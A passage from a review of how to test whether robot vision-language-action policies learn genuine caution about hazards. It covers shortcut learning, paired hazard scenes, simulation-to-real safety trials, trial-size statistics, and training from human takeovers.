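*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) then turned sliding off for its navigation benchmark and listed four other simulators that had it on by default, including AI2-THOR. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) also turned it off and counted a run as failed after 40 collisions. But *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that Habitat still has sliding on by default, and that one of the published methods it checked appears to have left it on.

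### Shortcuts in general robot policies

Most recent research on shortcuts concerns ordinary tasks, but the same faults could affect hazard training. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0 further on real recordings in which one camera position always came with one instruction and a second position with another. When they paired the first camera position with the second instruction, the robot carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to use the camera position to decide what to do.

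Xing and colleagues found a similar fault in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. They attribute this to how such collections are built, by combining many smaller datasets that each have little variety and almost no overlap with the others. A policy can therefore tell from the background which dataset a scene came from, and so which task to do.

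For two datasets with no overlap, they measure how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the background, is tied to a relevant one, such as the object's position:

strength of the link = 4 / (variety + 4)

The variety, in bits, is the sum of each feature's entropy within each dataset. If each dataset has one background and one object position, the variety is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. If each dataset has eight equally likely backgrounds and eight equally likely positions, each of the four entropies is 3 bits, so the variety is 12 bits and the strength is 0.25.

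The lower number is only weak reassurance for a team training on hazards. If the dangerous scenes use eight kitchens and the safe scenes use eight others, the kitchen still perfectly predicts whether a scene is dangerous, so the policy can memorise the eight dangerous ones. More kitchens make this shortcut harder to learn, but removing it requires using the same kitchens with and without the hazard. Xing and colleagues also recommend overlap between datasets.

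The choice of model also affects whether a robot learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained seven VLA variants on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl. Some variants never took the shortcut, while others trained on the same recordings often did. A variant built on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark results of the vision-language models they used, often took the shortcut and had a low success rate.

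They also found a way to estimate the risk of a shortcut without running the robot. They record the network's internal activity for each of the two training combinations, then for a swapped one, and compute

margin = (distance to the activity for the instructed task − distance to the activity for the familiar camera position) / distance between the two

If the swapped case is 8 units from the instructed task and 3 from the familiar camera position, and the task and camera position are 10 units apart, the margin is (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5. A positive margin means the network is following the camera position. Across 21 combinations of model and camera change, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot took the shortcut.

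Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to predict the task from the image features and adjusts those features to make the prediction harder, so that the policy relies more on the instruction. They report that this often removed the shortcut, in simulation and on real robots. But scrubbing could make a policy worse at noticing hazards. An instruction to carry a glass to the table doesn't mention the open laptop, so a policy that relies more on the words and less on the picture might miss the laptop.

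### A checking procedure

A team can check for both faults in five steps, starting with the two comparisons that define learned caution:

1. Run the policy in pairs of scenes that are identical except for the hazard, with the same random numbers, and compare its paths.
2. Swap the 3D models and backgrounds while keeping the hazard. SafeVLA's colour and light test did this for the look of the house, and new colours alone made the robot less careful.
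3. Remove the suspected cue, or put it in a harmless scene.
4. Run the policy in a second physics engine, and change any assumption that both engines share.
5. Record when the policy starts to react to the hazard.

The red-handled knife shows how steps 1 to 3 fit together. The team places a knife or a spoon beside the robot's path, with a red or a black handle, and measures how far away the arm stays. These distances are invented:

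| Object beside the path | Red handle | Black handle |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 20 cm | 7 cm |
| Spoon | 18 cm | 5 cm |

Replacing the spoon with a knife adds 2 centimetres, while replacing the black handle with a red one adds 13. A team that compared only the red-handled knife with the black-handled spoon would see a 15-centimetre difference and conclude that the robot had learned to avoid knives.

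A second engine can reveal only errors that the two engines don't share. AI2-THOR also let agents slide along walls, so moving the Habitat agents there would not have revealed the problem. The wheelchair fault was in the scene description, so a new engine that loaded the same scene would also have held the chair in place. The team should therefore list what the simulator treats as immovable, unbreakable or infinitely strong, and change each in turn.

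If two engines disagree, the more detailed one isn't always more reliable. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) trained and tested navigation policies in Habitat and iGibson, then ran a robot in a real office lobby arranged to match a scan. It concluded that policies trained in lower-fidelity simulation transferred better.

### Safe and unsafe twins

*HazardArena* is the most developed version of the paired test for robot arms. Each unsafe scenario has a safe twin with the same layout and movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of a hob. The simulator records an attempt when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, a commitment when the robot reaches a position from which the harm is nearly certain, and a success when it completes the job. Success rates alone can make a clumsy robot look cautious. When the task was to push an object into a power socket, a VLA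 called NORA succeeded slightly less often than another, VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but reached the commitment stage more often (62% against 46%).

In one experiment, researchers trained four VLAs further on safe demonstrations only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. The researchers then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the robot approaches the object but returns to its starting position before the dangerous step. They tested π0 on a real Franka arm after each kind of training, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless stand-ins for the hazards. The table shows how often π0 completed each task.

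| Task | Safe twin, safe training only | Safe twin, with refusals | Unsafe twin, safe training only | Unsafe twin, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Push an object into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Throw away a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Throw away valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |

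Refusal training cut completed hazards from 39.6% to 0.4% on average, and the robot remained about as good at the safe tasks, so it didn't avoid hazards simply by ceasing to act. But the result doesn't establish that the robot recognises danger. The hazardous tasks and their safe twins differ in their instructions as well as their objects, so the policy could have learned to refuse certain words. The real-world trials also count only completed hazards, which leaves out runs where the robot attempted the hazardous task but failed.

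The simulated results give some reason to suspect a shortcut. Most of the remaining failures occurred where the safe and unsafe twins were hard to tell apart by appearance or wording, as in the baby task. *HazardArena* attributes this to the policy matching surface patterns. The baby task produced no completed hazards on the real arm, and this difference remains unexplained.

The researchers also tested a separate safety judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, by removing one of its inputs at a time. With both picture and instruction, it caught 83% of unsafe cases. With the instruction alone, it caught 92% but raised more false alarms (25%, up from 14%). With the picture alone, it caught 24%, so it relied mostly on the instruction.

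A stricter paired test would keep the instruction the same and change only the scene. For example, the robot could be told to "carry the glass to the table" in two kitchens, with a laptop open beside its path in one and closed in a drawer in the other.

### Whether the reaction comes before the accident

A robot can have fewer accidents without anticipating them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this in simulated driving. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence, to compare each view with descriptions of good driving and of an imminent crash. They added the good-driving score to the reward. They averaged the danger score over each round of 20,000 training steps and used it to adjust the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for collisions. The policy drove from numerical measurements and never received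 the pictures.

The table shows the share of test runs with catastrophic cost, meaning more than four times the limit.

| Simulated test | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, light traffic on a small map | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium traffic and map | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, dense traffic on a large map | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, car among hazards | 13.2% | 12.7% |

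The signals helped only in dense traffic, and part of that gain may come from cars that did very little. In dense traffic, 28.6% of runs with CLIP had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% of runs without it.

Tetteh and Fleming then checked in a race-car simulator whether any CLIP score rose in the 1 to 40 steps before the car hit something. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for one that is always higher before a collision. All 96 results fell between 0.149 and 0.497. The good-driving score dropped before a collision, but so did the danger score, so the drop in the good-driving score is weak evidence of a warning. A related score could recognise a collision already in progress, with an AUROC of 0.78.

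Averaging over 20,000 steps would have erased any warning, since the average is the same whether the danger score rose before or after the crash. Removing the danger score barely changed the multiplier, so it can't explain the gain in dense traffic. The researchers didn't run the timing test in MetaDrive, where that gain occurred, and none of the race cars completed a single stage of the course. The study therefore doesn't rule out such signals giving a warning elsewhere.

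For the kitchen robot, a team can use the paired scenes to measure how early the arm reacts to the laptop. The team finds the moment when the path with the laptop first differs from the path without it by more than the normal variation between runs, then calculates the time left until the arm would reach the laptop. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, a change 1.5 seconds ahead leaves plenty of time, but a change 0.1 seconds ahead is too late, even if the glass happens to stay upright in that run.

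### Recognising danger and choosing a safer movement

A robot that reacts in time still has to pick a better movement. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) argues that researchers often test only whether a model recognises danger. He had a VLA propose 16 short movements at a time in simulation, and a filter tested the first in an exact copy of the simulated scene. If that movement broke a rule, such as moving another object by more than 5 millimetres, the filter tried the other 15 and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 broke a rule, it also tried lifting the arm out of the way. With the filter, the share of π0.5's rollouts without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0% on ten longer table-top tasks.

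Bolla then trained networks to predict the violations without the exact copy. They recognised dangerous situations well, with an AUROC of up to 0.864 pooled over all situations, but a network that received only the situation, without the proposed movement, also scored 0.864. The networks that did receive the movement were barely better than guessing at ranking the 16 movements within one situation, with an AUROC of 0.551 to 0.560.

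A model can do well on one measure and fail the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of movements near the laptop are unsafe and 10% of those far from it are. If half of all movements are near the laptop, a model that gives those a risk of 0.9 and all others 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.90. But it rates all movements near the laptop the same, so it can't help the robot find a safe one there.

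Choosing a safe movement also requires more precise information about the scene than recognising an unsafe one. When Bolla shifted the objects in the copy by a typical error of 2.35 millimetres, the filter still recognised unsafe movements well (AUROC 0.95), but it picked a safe alternative only 61% of the time, down from 100%. A random choice would have been safe 28% of the time. Position errors in a reconstructed kitchen can easily be larger than 2.35 millimetres.

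Bolla's results also suggest that a robot may not need to rank many movements. Trying only the lifting motions whenever π0.5's first movement looked unsafe came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety on two sets of tasks, though the robot finished somewhat fewer of the longer tasks. SafeLoop's decider also relies on a simple retreat. The learned networks might improve with better data, since only 1,641 of their 46,202 training situations included both safe and unsafe movements. The exact filter isn't ready for a real arm because it took 5 to 8 seconds to find an alternative on Bolla's computer, while the robot carries out each movement in a quarter of a second.

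## Testing on a real robot whether the caution carries over

Paired scenes can show that a policy reacts to an open laptop in simulation, but only trials on a physical robot can show whether it still reacts when the motors lag, the camera image is grainy and the glass slips. Few projects have run such trials. Peng and colleagues compared their safety benchmark with 11 others and listed only three of those as having any trial on a real robot. The number is at least four, because they list *HazardArena* as simulation-only although it reports trials on a Franka arm.

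### Two policies in two worlds

To measure how much caution survives, a team needs a safety-trained policy and a baseline, meaning a policy with the same training except for the safety signal. It runs both in simulation and on the robot, in the same scenes. Suppose the kitchen robot spills water on the laptop at these invented rates:

| Policy | Simulation | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 60% |
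| Safety-trained | 10% | 45% |

Safety training prevents 30 spills per 100 rollouts in simulation and 15 on the robot, so half the benefit carried over. A team that tested only the safety-trained policy would see spills rise from 10% in simulation to 45% on the robot and might conclude that the training was useless. If the team skipped the simulated runs, it would see that training reduced spills on the robot from 60% to 45%, but not that the reduction was twice as large in simulation.

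The baseline should start from the same model and learn from the same number of demonstrations, because a policy with more practice will probably bump into less. The team can match the scenes by laying the simulated camera view over the real one and moving the objects until they line up. It should use many layouts, since 30 repeats of one layout only measure the robot's behaviour in that layout. It should run the policies in random order, because motors warm up and daylight changes during an afternoon. Finally, it should include kitchens without the laptop and record whether the arm touched anything relevant, so that a slow or inactive robot isn't mistaken for a careful one.

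### Staging harm safely

*HazardArena*'s unlit cigarette and unplugged power strip removed the danger and kept the appearance. A stand-in is more useful if it also measures how bad the contact was. A team could use these in the kitchen:

| Harm | Stand-in | What to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water on a laptop | A dead laptop with water-sensitive paper on the keys | Where the water landed and how much | Whether the laptop would have survived |
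| A broken glass | A plastic glass of the same weight with a motion sensor in its base | The hardest knock | Shards, and how real glass slips |
| A burn | A cold hob with its warning light on | How close the arm came | What heat does to the gripper |
| A cut | A blunt knife with dye on its edge | What the edge touched | How deep the cut would be |
| A blow to a person | A padded dummy hand on a force sensor | Peak force and its duration | Flinching or grabbing back |

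The stand-in has to look to the robot like the object it replaces. The policy may treat a glass with a sensor taped to the outside as a new object and handle it differently.

A final count of broken objects also misses close calls and rough handling. Some benchmarks count collisions and slips, or measure how jerkily the arm moves. Kim and colleagues consider these measures relevant to safety but note that they don't show when the risk first appeared or whether anything intervened before harm. A team can track both by recording the time of every contact and change of course.

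Scorers also have to judge ambiguous outcomes, such as whether a wobbling bottle counts as toppled. A scorer who knows which policy is running and hopes the new one will win may judge these cases in its favour. The team should therefore write down the definitions before the first rollout, film every rollout, remove the policy's name from the videos, and have two people score them separately. If the same people also score videos of the simulated rollouts, the same standard applies in simulation and on the real robot. The team should also decide in advance how to count emergency stops. If a rollout counts as safe when a supervisor halts the arm just before it hits the dummy hand, a supervisor with quick reactions will make the policy look more careful than it is.

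### How many trials are enough

A clean record proves less than it seems to. If the robot has an accident with probability p in each rollout, the chance of n clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest accident rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a robot has no accidents in n rollouts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accident rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 rollouts without an accident, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a kitchen robot that carries 20 glasses a day would have an accident every five days on average. After 30 clean rollouts, a common size for a robot trial, the rate could still be almost 10%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a team would need 30,000 clean rollouts, which would take six weeks of continuous running at two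 minutes each.

Comparing two policies takes fewer trials when the difference between them is large. The approximate number is

rollouts per policy = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of unsafe behaviour. The factor 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Baseline unsafe | Safety-trained unsafe | Rollouts per policy |
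|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 196 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

Small trials can therefore confirm a large improvement in a clumsy robot, but not that a fairly careful robot has become twice as careful. Both formulas account only for chance. They assume that the tested scenes resemble the ones where the robot will work, and running more rollouts can't correct for errors in the simulator's physics.

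### The same tasks in simulation and on a real arm

Peng and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of simulated and real safety among the trials here. They tested π0.5, π0 and GR00T, each fine-tuned on safe demonstrations, on two tasks with a Franka arm. The robot had to pick an object out of crowded tableware in the first task and clear a drawer's path before opening it in the second. Dropping or toppling an object broke the safety rule in both.

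The researchers built one physical scene for each task to mirror a simulated one. For each task, each policy ran 30 times in the unchanged scene and 30 times in a changed one. In half of the changed-scene rollouts the target object looked different, and in the other half the objects were in different positions. The 12 combinations of policy, task and scene gave 360 rollouts in simulation and 360 on the real robot. The table gives counts out of 30 rollouts.

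| Task and scene | Policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, unchanged | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, changed | π0.5 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Drawer, unchanged | π0.5 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
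| | π0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Drawer, changed | π0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates, 0.88 for safe success rates, and 0.09 for violation rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated and real rates rise together in a straight line, while 0.09 means there is almost no relationship.

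The simulator closely matched the real success rate but underestimated how often the robots broke the rule. They reached the goal 131 times in simulation and 134 times in reality, but broke the rule in 4 of the simulated successes and 32 of the real ones. Counting failed rollouts too, there were 46 violations in simulation and 123 in reality.

Almost all of that difference came from the changed scenes. In the unchanged scenes, the policies broke the rule in 27 of 180 simulated rollouts and 33 of 180 real ones. In the changed scenes, they broke it in 19 simulated rollouts and 90 real ones. A team that had checked its simulator only in unchanged scenes would have found it quite accurate. The published counts combine new appearances with new positions, so it is unclear which change did more harm.

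### Why the ranking carried over and the violation rate didn't

The three policies ranked in the same order for safe success in all four settings, in simulation and on the robot. Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is. This holds if "safer" means finishing more tasks without breaking the rule, but not if it means breaking the rule less often. In the changed drawer scenes, π0.5 had the fewest violations in simulation and the most on the robot, while GR00T went from the most to the fewest. GR00T may have looked safe on the robot because it did little. It failed without a violation in 25 of 30 real rollouts, but the counts don't show in how many of those the arm never touched anything.

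Safe success carried over largely because it measures skill. In simulation, 127 of the 131 successes were safe, so ranking the policies by safe success was almost the same as ranking them by success. Simulated and real trials test a policy's ability to find and grasp an object in much the same way. Small errors rarely matter for that, but a centimetre can determine whether a violation occurs.

In an invented example, one policy clears a bottle by an average of 3 centimetres and another by 1.5. In simulation the arm's path varies by about half a centimetre, so both policies will probably record zero violations in 30 rollouts. On the real arm the path varies by 2 centimetres. The first policy now hits the bottle in about 7% of rollouts and the second in about 23%. The simulated clearances would have predicted this difference, but the violation count doesn't include them. A team that records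 the clearance in every simulated rollout, as well as the collisions, could rank the policies before either hits anything.

Low counts partly explain why the violation correlation was only 0.09. The tableware task had no simulated violations, so no correlation can be calculated for that task alone. But the six drawer combinations alone give a correlation of about 0.02, so the zeros aren't the only reason it is low. The simulated drawer counts ranged only from 4 to 12 out of 30, little more variation than chance would produce if every policy had the same true rate. There are also only twelve points. If they are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the violation correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The interval for the safe success correlation runs from about 0.6 to 0.97.

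Low counts can't explain the gap between simulated and real results on the tableware task. The three models broke the rule in 57 of 180 rollouts on the physical arm (32%), but never in the full simulated benchmark's 2,475 rollouts with crowded tableware. By the rule of three, their simulated rate was below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. More simulated rollouts would have made that estimate more precise, but no closer to the real rate.

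Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A program judged the simulated rollouts from exact object positions, while the operator judged the real ones by eye and might have counted bumps that the program would ignore. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. But the operator's strictness probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because the operator recorded only 4 violations in 90 rollouts with the unchanged tableware and 53 in 90 with the changed tableware.

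All three policies had learned from safe demonstrations, so the trial also had no baseline on the real arm. It therefore tests whether simulated violation rates predict real ones, but not whether the safety training made the physical robot more careful.

### A trial with a baseline

Balaji and colleagues trained policies in OmniGibson and tested them on a Franka arm, which had to shelve a cereal box among fragile objects and pour at least 10 millilitres of water into a cup without wetting a laptop. They compared a damage-aware policy, which copied only the demonstrations left after the damaging ones were removed, with a policy that copied operators who saw no health bars.

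Each policy ran ten times per task. The researchers judged safety by looking for visible damage, spills or unsafe contact.

| Result | Comparison policy | Damage-aware policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Completed it safely | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The damage-aware policy finished about as many tasks, so it didn't become safer by doing less. With 20 rollouts, though, the rates are imprecise. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit an observed rate p:

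centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, the centre is 0.71 and the half-width 0.18, so the comparison policy's true rate of unsafe behaviour probably lies between 53% and 89%. The same calculation gives 5% to 36% for the damage-aware policy. The two ranges don't overlap, so the gap between the policies is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of anywhere from about 30 to 77 percentage points would fit the data.

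The rate fell from 75% to 15%, a drop of 60 percentage points, or 80%. Balaji and colleagues call this a 60% reduction.

The two policies differed in more than the damage signal. The comparison policy used only the half of the demonstrations that was recorded without health bars. The damage-aware policy used both halves, so it may have had more examples, and some of its examples came from operators who had watched the bars. To isolate the effect of the filter, a team would need to give both policies the same number of demonstrations from the same operators.

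The policies also received the positions of the objects instead of camera images, so neither had to recognise a laptop or notice that a bottle was close to the edge. The trial is good evidence that a careful movement learned in simulation can work on a real arm when another system locates the hazards. If that system misses a laptop in the kitchen, the policy has no way to avoid it. Receiving the positions directly may be one reason the result was better than in the trial by Peng and colleagues, whose policies worked from cameras, although the two projects also used different tasks and models.

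### What a video can show

After their simulated tests of SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues deployed a policy on hardware for one pick-up task. The robot was a pair of Realman arms with PsiBot hands and a single camera. They took four measures to narrow the reality gap:

- **Perception:** A pre-trained model, FoundationPose, turned the camera images into object positions and orientations for the policy.
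- **Motor control:** The policy chose where the hand should go or which action to take, and a separate controller moved the joints.
- **Simulator settings:** They tuned the simulated controllers and the timing of actions until the simulated arm moved like the real one.
- **Data processing:** They used the same pose estimator and the same software for calculating joint angles in both worlds.

Any team that moves a policy to hardware could use these measures, and the last one takes little effort but is easy to forget. The evidence that they preserved the robot's caution is a set of videos. Zhang and colleagues write that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and that the transfer validates learning safety constraints in simulation. They don't give the number of attempts, the success rate or the violation rate, and they don't report running the policy without safety training on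 the same arms.

Videos of successful runs show that the robot can behave safely, but not how reliably it does so. For example, a robot that commits a violation in 45% of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing five hypothetical runs without any violations. Without a baseline, it is also unclear whether safety training helped, since a policy without that training might have avoided the same obstacles.

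The hardware test also covered only a small part of what the simulated results measured. Finding and fetching objects accounted for 89% of the baseline's simulated cost over the three tasks, and the real arms did neither. The simulated policy worked from camera images, while the real one received object poses. Zhang and colleagues chose their starting model partly because it succeeded in 56% of earlier real-world trials, but that figure measures how often it completed the task, not how safely.

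### Transfer as a question of safety evidence

Kim and colleagues propose asking what each safety result supports and what it leaves unproven. They distinguish formal guarantees, which hold under stated assumptions, from statistical evidence and from empirical evidence that a method helped in the conditions its developers tested. They also argue that reliability and robustness count as evidence of safety only when linked to a reduction in hazards.

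A success rate that holds up on the real robot is evidence only that the skill transferred. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, two success counts were almost the same, but one included eight times as many unsafe successes as the other. To support a safety claim, a team has to measure safety separately on the robot, and measure it again when the scene changes or the policy moves to a different arm.

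The table lists the hardware trials discussed here alongside others from earlier sections that counted unsafe behaviour or limit violations. The rates can't be compared across rows because each project defines unsafe behaviour differently.

| Trial | Real rollouts | Without the safety method | With it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 360 | Not tested | 34% violations (13% in simulation) | No baseline on the robot |
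| Balaji and colleagues | 20 per policy | 75% unsafe | 15% unsafe | Object positions supplied; demonstrations differed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Videos only |
| *SafeLoop* | 25 per task, three tasks | Higher hazard rate | Hazards down 78% | Risk predictor needed real labels |
| *HazardArena* | 100 per instruction | 39.6% completed the hazard | 0.4% | Instructions also differed |
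| *SafeDojo* | 50 per policy | 36% safe completion with a rival safety method | 70% | Prior training on real, collision-free demonstrations |
| As and colleagues, walking robot | 10 per policy | Over the penalty limit | Within the limit | The limit protected only the robot's legs |
| As and colleagues, race car | 5 per policy | Over the penalty limit | Within the limit | Fixed obstacles and exact position |
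| *RedVLA* | 10 per task | Over 80% unsafe | Not tested | No safety-trained policy on the robot |

Google DeepMind also found unsafe behaviour on hardware when it checked its video model with real props, but the paper gives no rate to include in the table.

In every comparison in the table, the developers' own method did better. That may be because the methods work, but developers also have more reason to publish successful trials, and they know which tasks suit their method. The clearest negative result is the 0.09 from Peng and colleagues, who were testing their simulator and not proposing a new training method.

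An independent team could test one method in one kitchen with 20 hours of robot time, at three minutes per rollout including the time to reset the scene. That allows 200 rollouts for the baseline and 200 for the safety-trained policy. Spread over 50 layouts, these would give the team a good chance of detecting a fall in spills from 20% to 10%. If rollouts in the same layout tend to end the same way, the team would need more layouts.

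## Combining simulated hazards with real human interventions

Developers can also collect safety data from a real robot by having a person watch it work and take over when something is about to go wrong. Each takeover, or intervention, produces a recording of what the robot was doing and how the person corrected it. These recordings differ from simulated accidents in almost every way that matters for training.

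| | Simulated hazards | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | Thousands | From about five per task to a few hundred |
| Physics and images | Approximate | Real |
| Label | Exact, such as which object broke and how hard the arm hit it | A person's decision to step in |
| Outcome | The accident runs to its end | The operator usually prevents it |
| Dangers covered | Those that somebody built | Those that come up while somebody is watching |

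### What a takeover leaves out

When an operator takes over as a glass tilts over a laptop, nobody finds out whether the water would have spilled. In an invented example, a kitchen robot passes an open laptop 1,000 times and a hob 1,000 times, and would cause damage on 50 passes of each if left alone. At the laptop, the operator prevents 40 of the 50 spills and also takes over on 60 harmless passes. The operator never takes over at the hob, because it looks the same hot and cold.

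| | Laptop | Hob |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of dangerous passes | 5% | 5% |
| Rate of takeovers | 10% | 0% |

A policy trained only to avoid takeovers would learn what worries the operator, so it would be too cautious around the laptop and careless around the hob. Recording the damage the operator missed would correct the figure for the hob, but only after 50 burns.

People also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), a project on folding clothes, the operator steps in when the robot's state is unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal, and all three get the same label, so a badly folded sleeve is labeled the same way as a trapped finger. Operators could largely fix this by pressing a button to record why they took over.

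*MILE* (2025) models the chance that a person intervenes as depending on how bad they expect the outcome to be and how much effort intervening takes. For example, someone may intervene to save a glass jar but let a plastic one fall. Under this model, not intervening is also evidence, since the person probably judged the risk acceptable.

The timing of interventions is the other difficulty. *Q-OIL* (2026) compared moments when people took over from a robot with moments when they didn't, and found that the robot's immediate action was about equally good in both. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two much better, because takeovers tended to follow a stall or a setback. How long people wait before intervening also depends on the person. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices and more experienced operators stepped in at significantly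 different times, and people who knew the robot gave it longer to recover on its own.

Suppose the arm turns towards the laptop and the operator takes over two seconds later. If the team marks only the last second before the takeover as bad, the turn counts as good behaviour. If it marks the last four seconds, it also labels two seconds of harmless movement before the turn as bad.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) accounts for delay in training by assuming that the expert steps in once the errors within a window of time add up to more than a threshold. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tested interventions that came a fixed number of steps late. An older method, RLIF, performed worse with the delay, while the new method, RIFT, still performed well and also tolerated many unnecessary and missed interventions. Programmed rules triggered these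 interventions on simple simulated bodies, so the result is weak evidence of how RIFT would perform with tired people supervising a robot in a kitchen.

### From DAgger to corrections for VLAs

DAgger suits a teacher program, which can easily supply the right action at every step, but a person finds it hard to say what they would do throughout a movement they aren't controlling. HG-DAgger (2018), the human-gated version, lets the person decide when to take over and trains the policy on the corrections. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods that followed. IWR gives the corrected segments more weight in training, and Expert Intervention Learning also treats the robot's behaviour just before a takeover as an example of what to avoid.

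Several recent systems train VLAs this way:

- *π*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and corrections. On some of the hardest tasks it more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failure rate.
- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, turn corrections into short language commands that the policy can learn from. Their robot reached 100% success on three tasks after 101 minutes of training on hardware.
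- *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistently. The policy stays close to the human correction in directions where people agree and has more freedom where they differ. It averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

These are all measures of task success. *BEE* also needed the fewest interventions on its real tasks. That count is closer to a safety measure, but it includes clumsy moments as well as dangerous ones. *BEE*'s rule about agreement could also backfire near a hazard. If half the operators steer left around the laptop and half steer right, their corrections differ widely in the direction that matters, so the policy would have the most freedom to go straight over it.

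Bahety and colleagues try to recover the reason for a takeover. The operator corrects the robot and also describes the problem in words, such as "keep the mug upright". A vision-language model then writes a small program that computes a cost:

cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term)

For example, after the robot has bumped a mug into a coffee machine, the gate is 1 while the robot is placing the mug near the machine and 0 otherwise. The correction term grows as the clearance shrinks, and the task term keeps the mug moving towards the tray. The weight λ balances the two. The VLA doesn't change. At each step it proposes several movements, another model predicts where each would take the mug, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

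The program also needs a threshold for when a clearance is too small. Bahety and colleagues multiply the gate by the correction term to get a score, then set the threshold to the lowest score recorded just before any takeover while the gate was open. This makes the method sensitive to false alarms. If three operators stepped in at scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and a nervous fourth at 0.1, the threshold is 0.1, and the robot starts correcting itself when nothing is wrong. A later step checks the program against all corrections of the same type, but these include the nervous operator's.

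With only five to eight corrections per task, the real robot averaged 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also worked with objects in new positions and in new scenes. Because some of the corrections concern collisions, this method comes closer to learned caution than the other systems do. But task progress doesn't measure how often the mug still hit the machine.

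### TRANSIC: repairing a simulated policy

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, used takeovers to fix the errors of a policy trained in simulation. The robot arm had to carry out four steps in assembling a small table. The method works like this:

1. A teacher policy with privileged information learns the task in simulation by trial and error. A student learns from it using point clouds, which are sets of 3D points that depth cameras can also measure.
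2. The student runs on the real arm while an operator watches and corrects it with a hand controller.
3. A second network, the residual policy, learns the difference between where the arm was before each correction and where the operator moved it.
4. A gate learns from the same recordings when a correction is needed.
5. The finished robot runs the simulated policy and adds the learned correction whenever the gate opens.

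Jiang and colleagues ran 20 real trials per task.

| Task | Corrected runs | Corrections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise the tabletop | 20 | 62 | 100% |
| Reach and grasp | 100 | 434 | 95% |
| Insert | 90 | 489 | 45% |
| Screw | 17 | 58 | 85% |

The average success rate was 81% with the learned gate and 82% when a person decided when to apply the correction, so the gate had learned the operators' timing well enough to nearly match their results. Insertion received the most corrections but still failed more than half the time.

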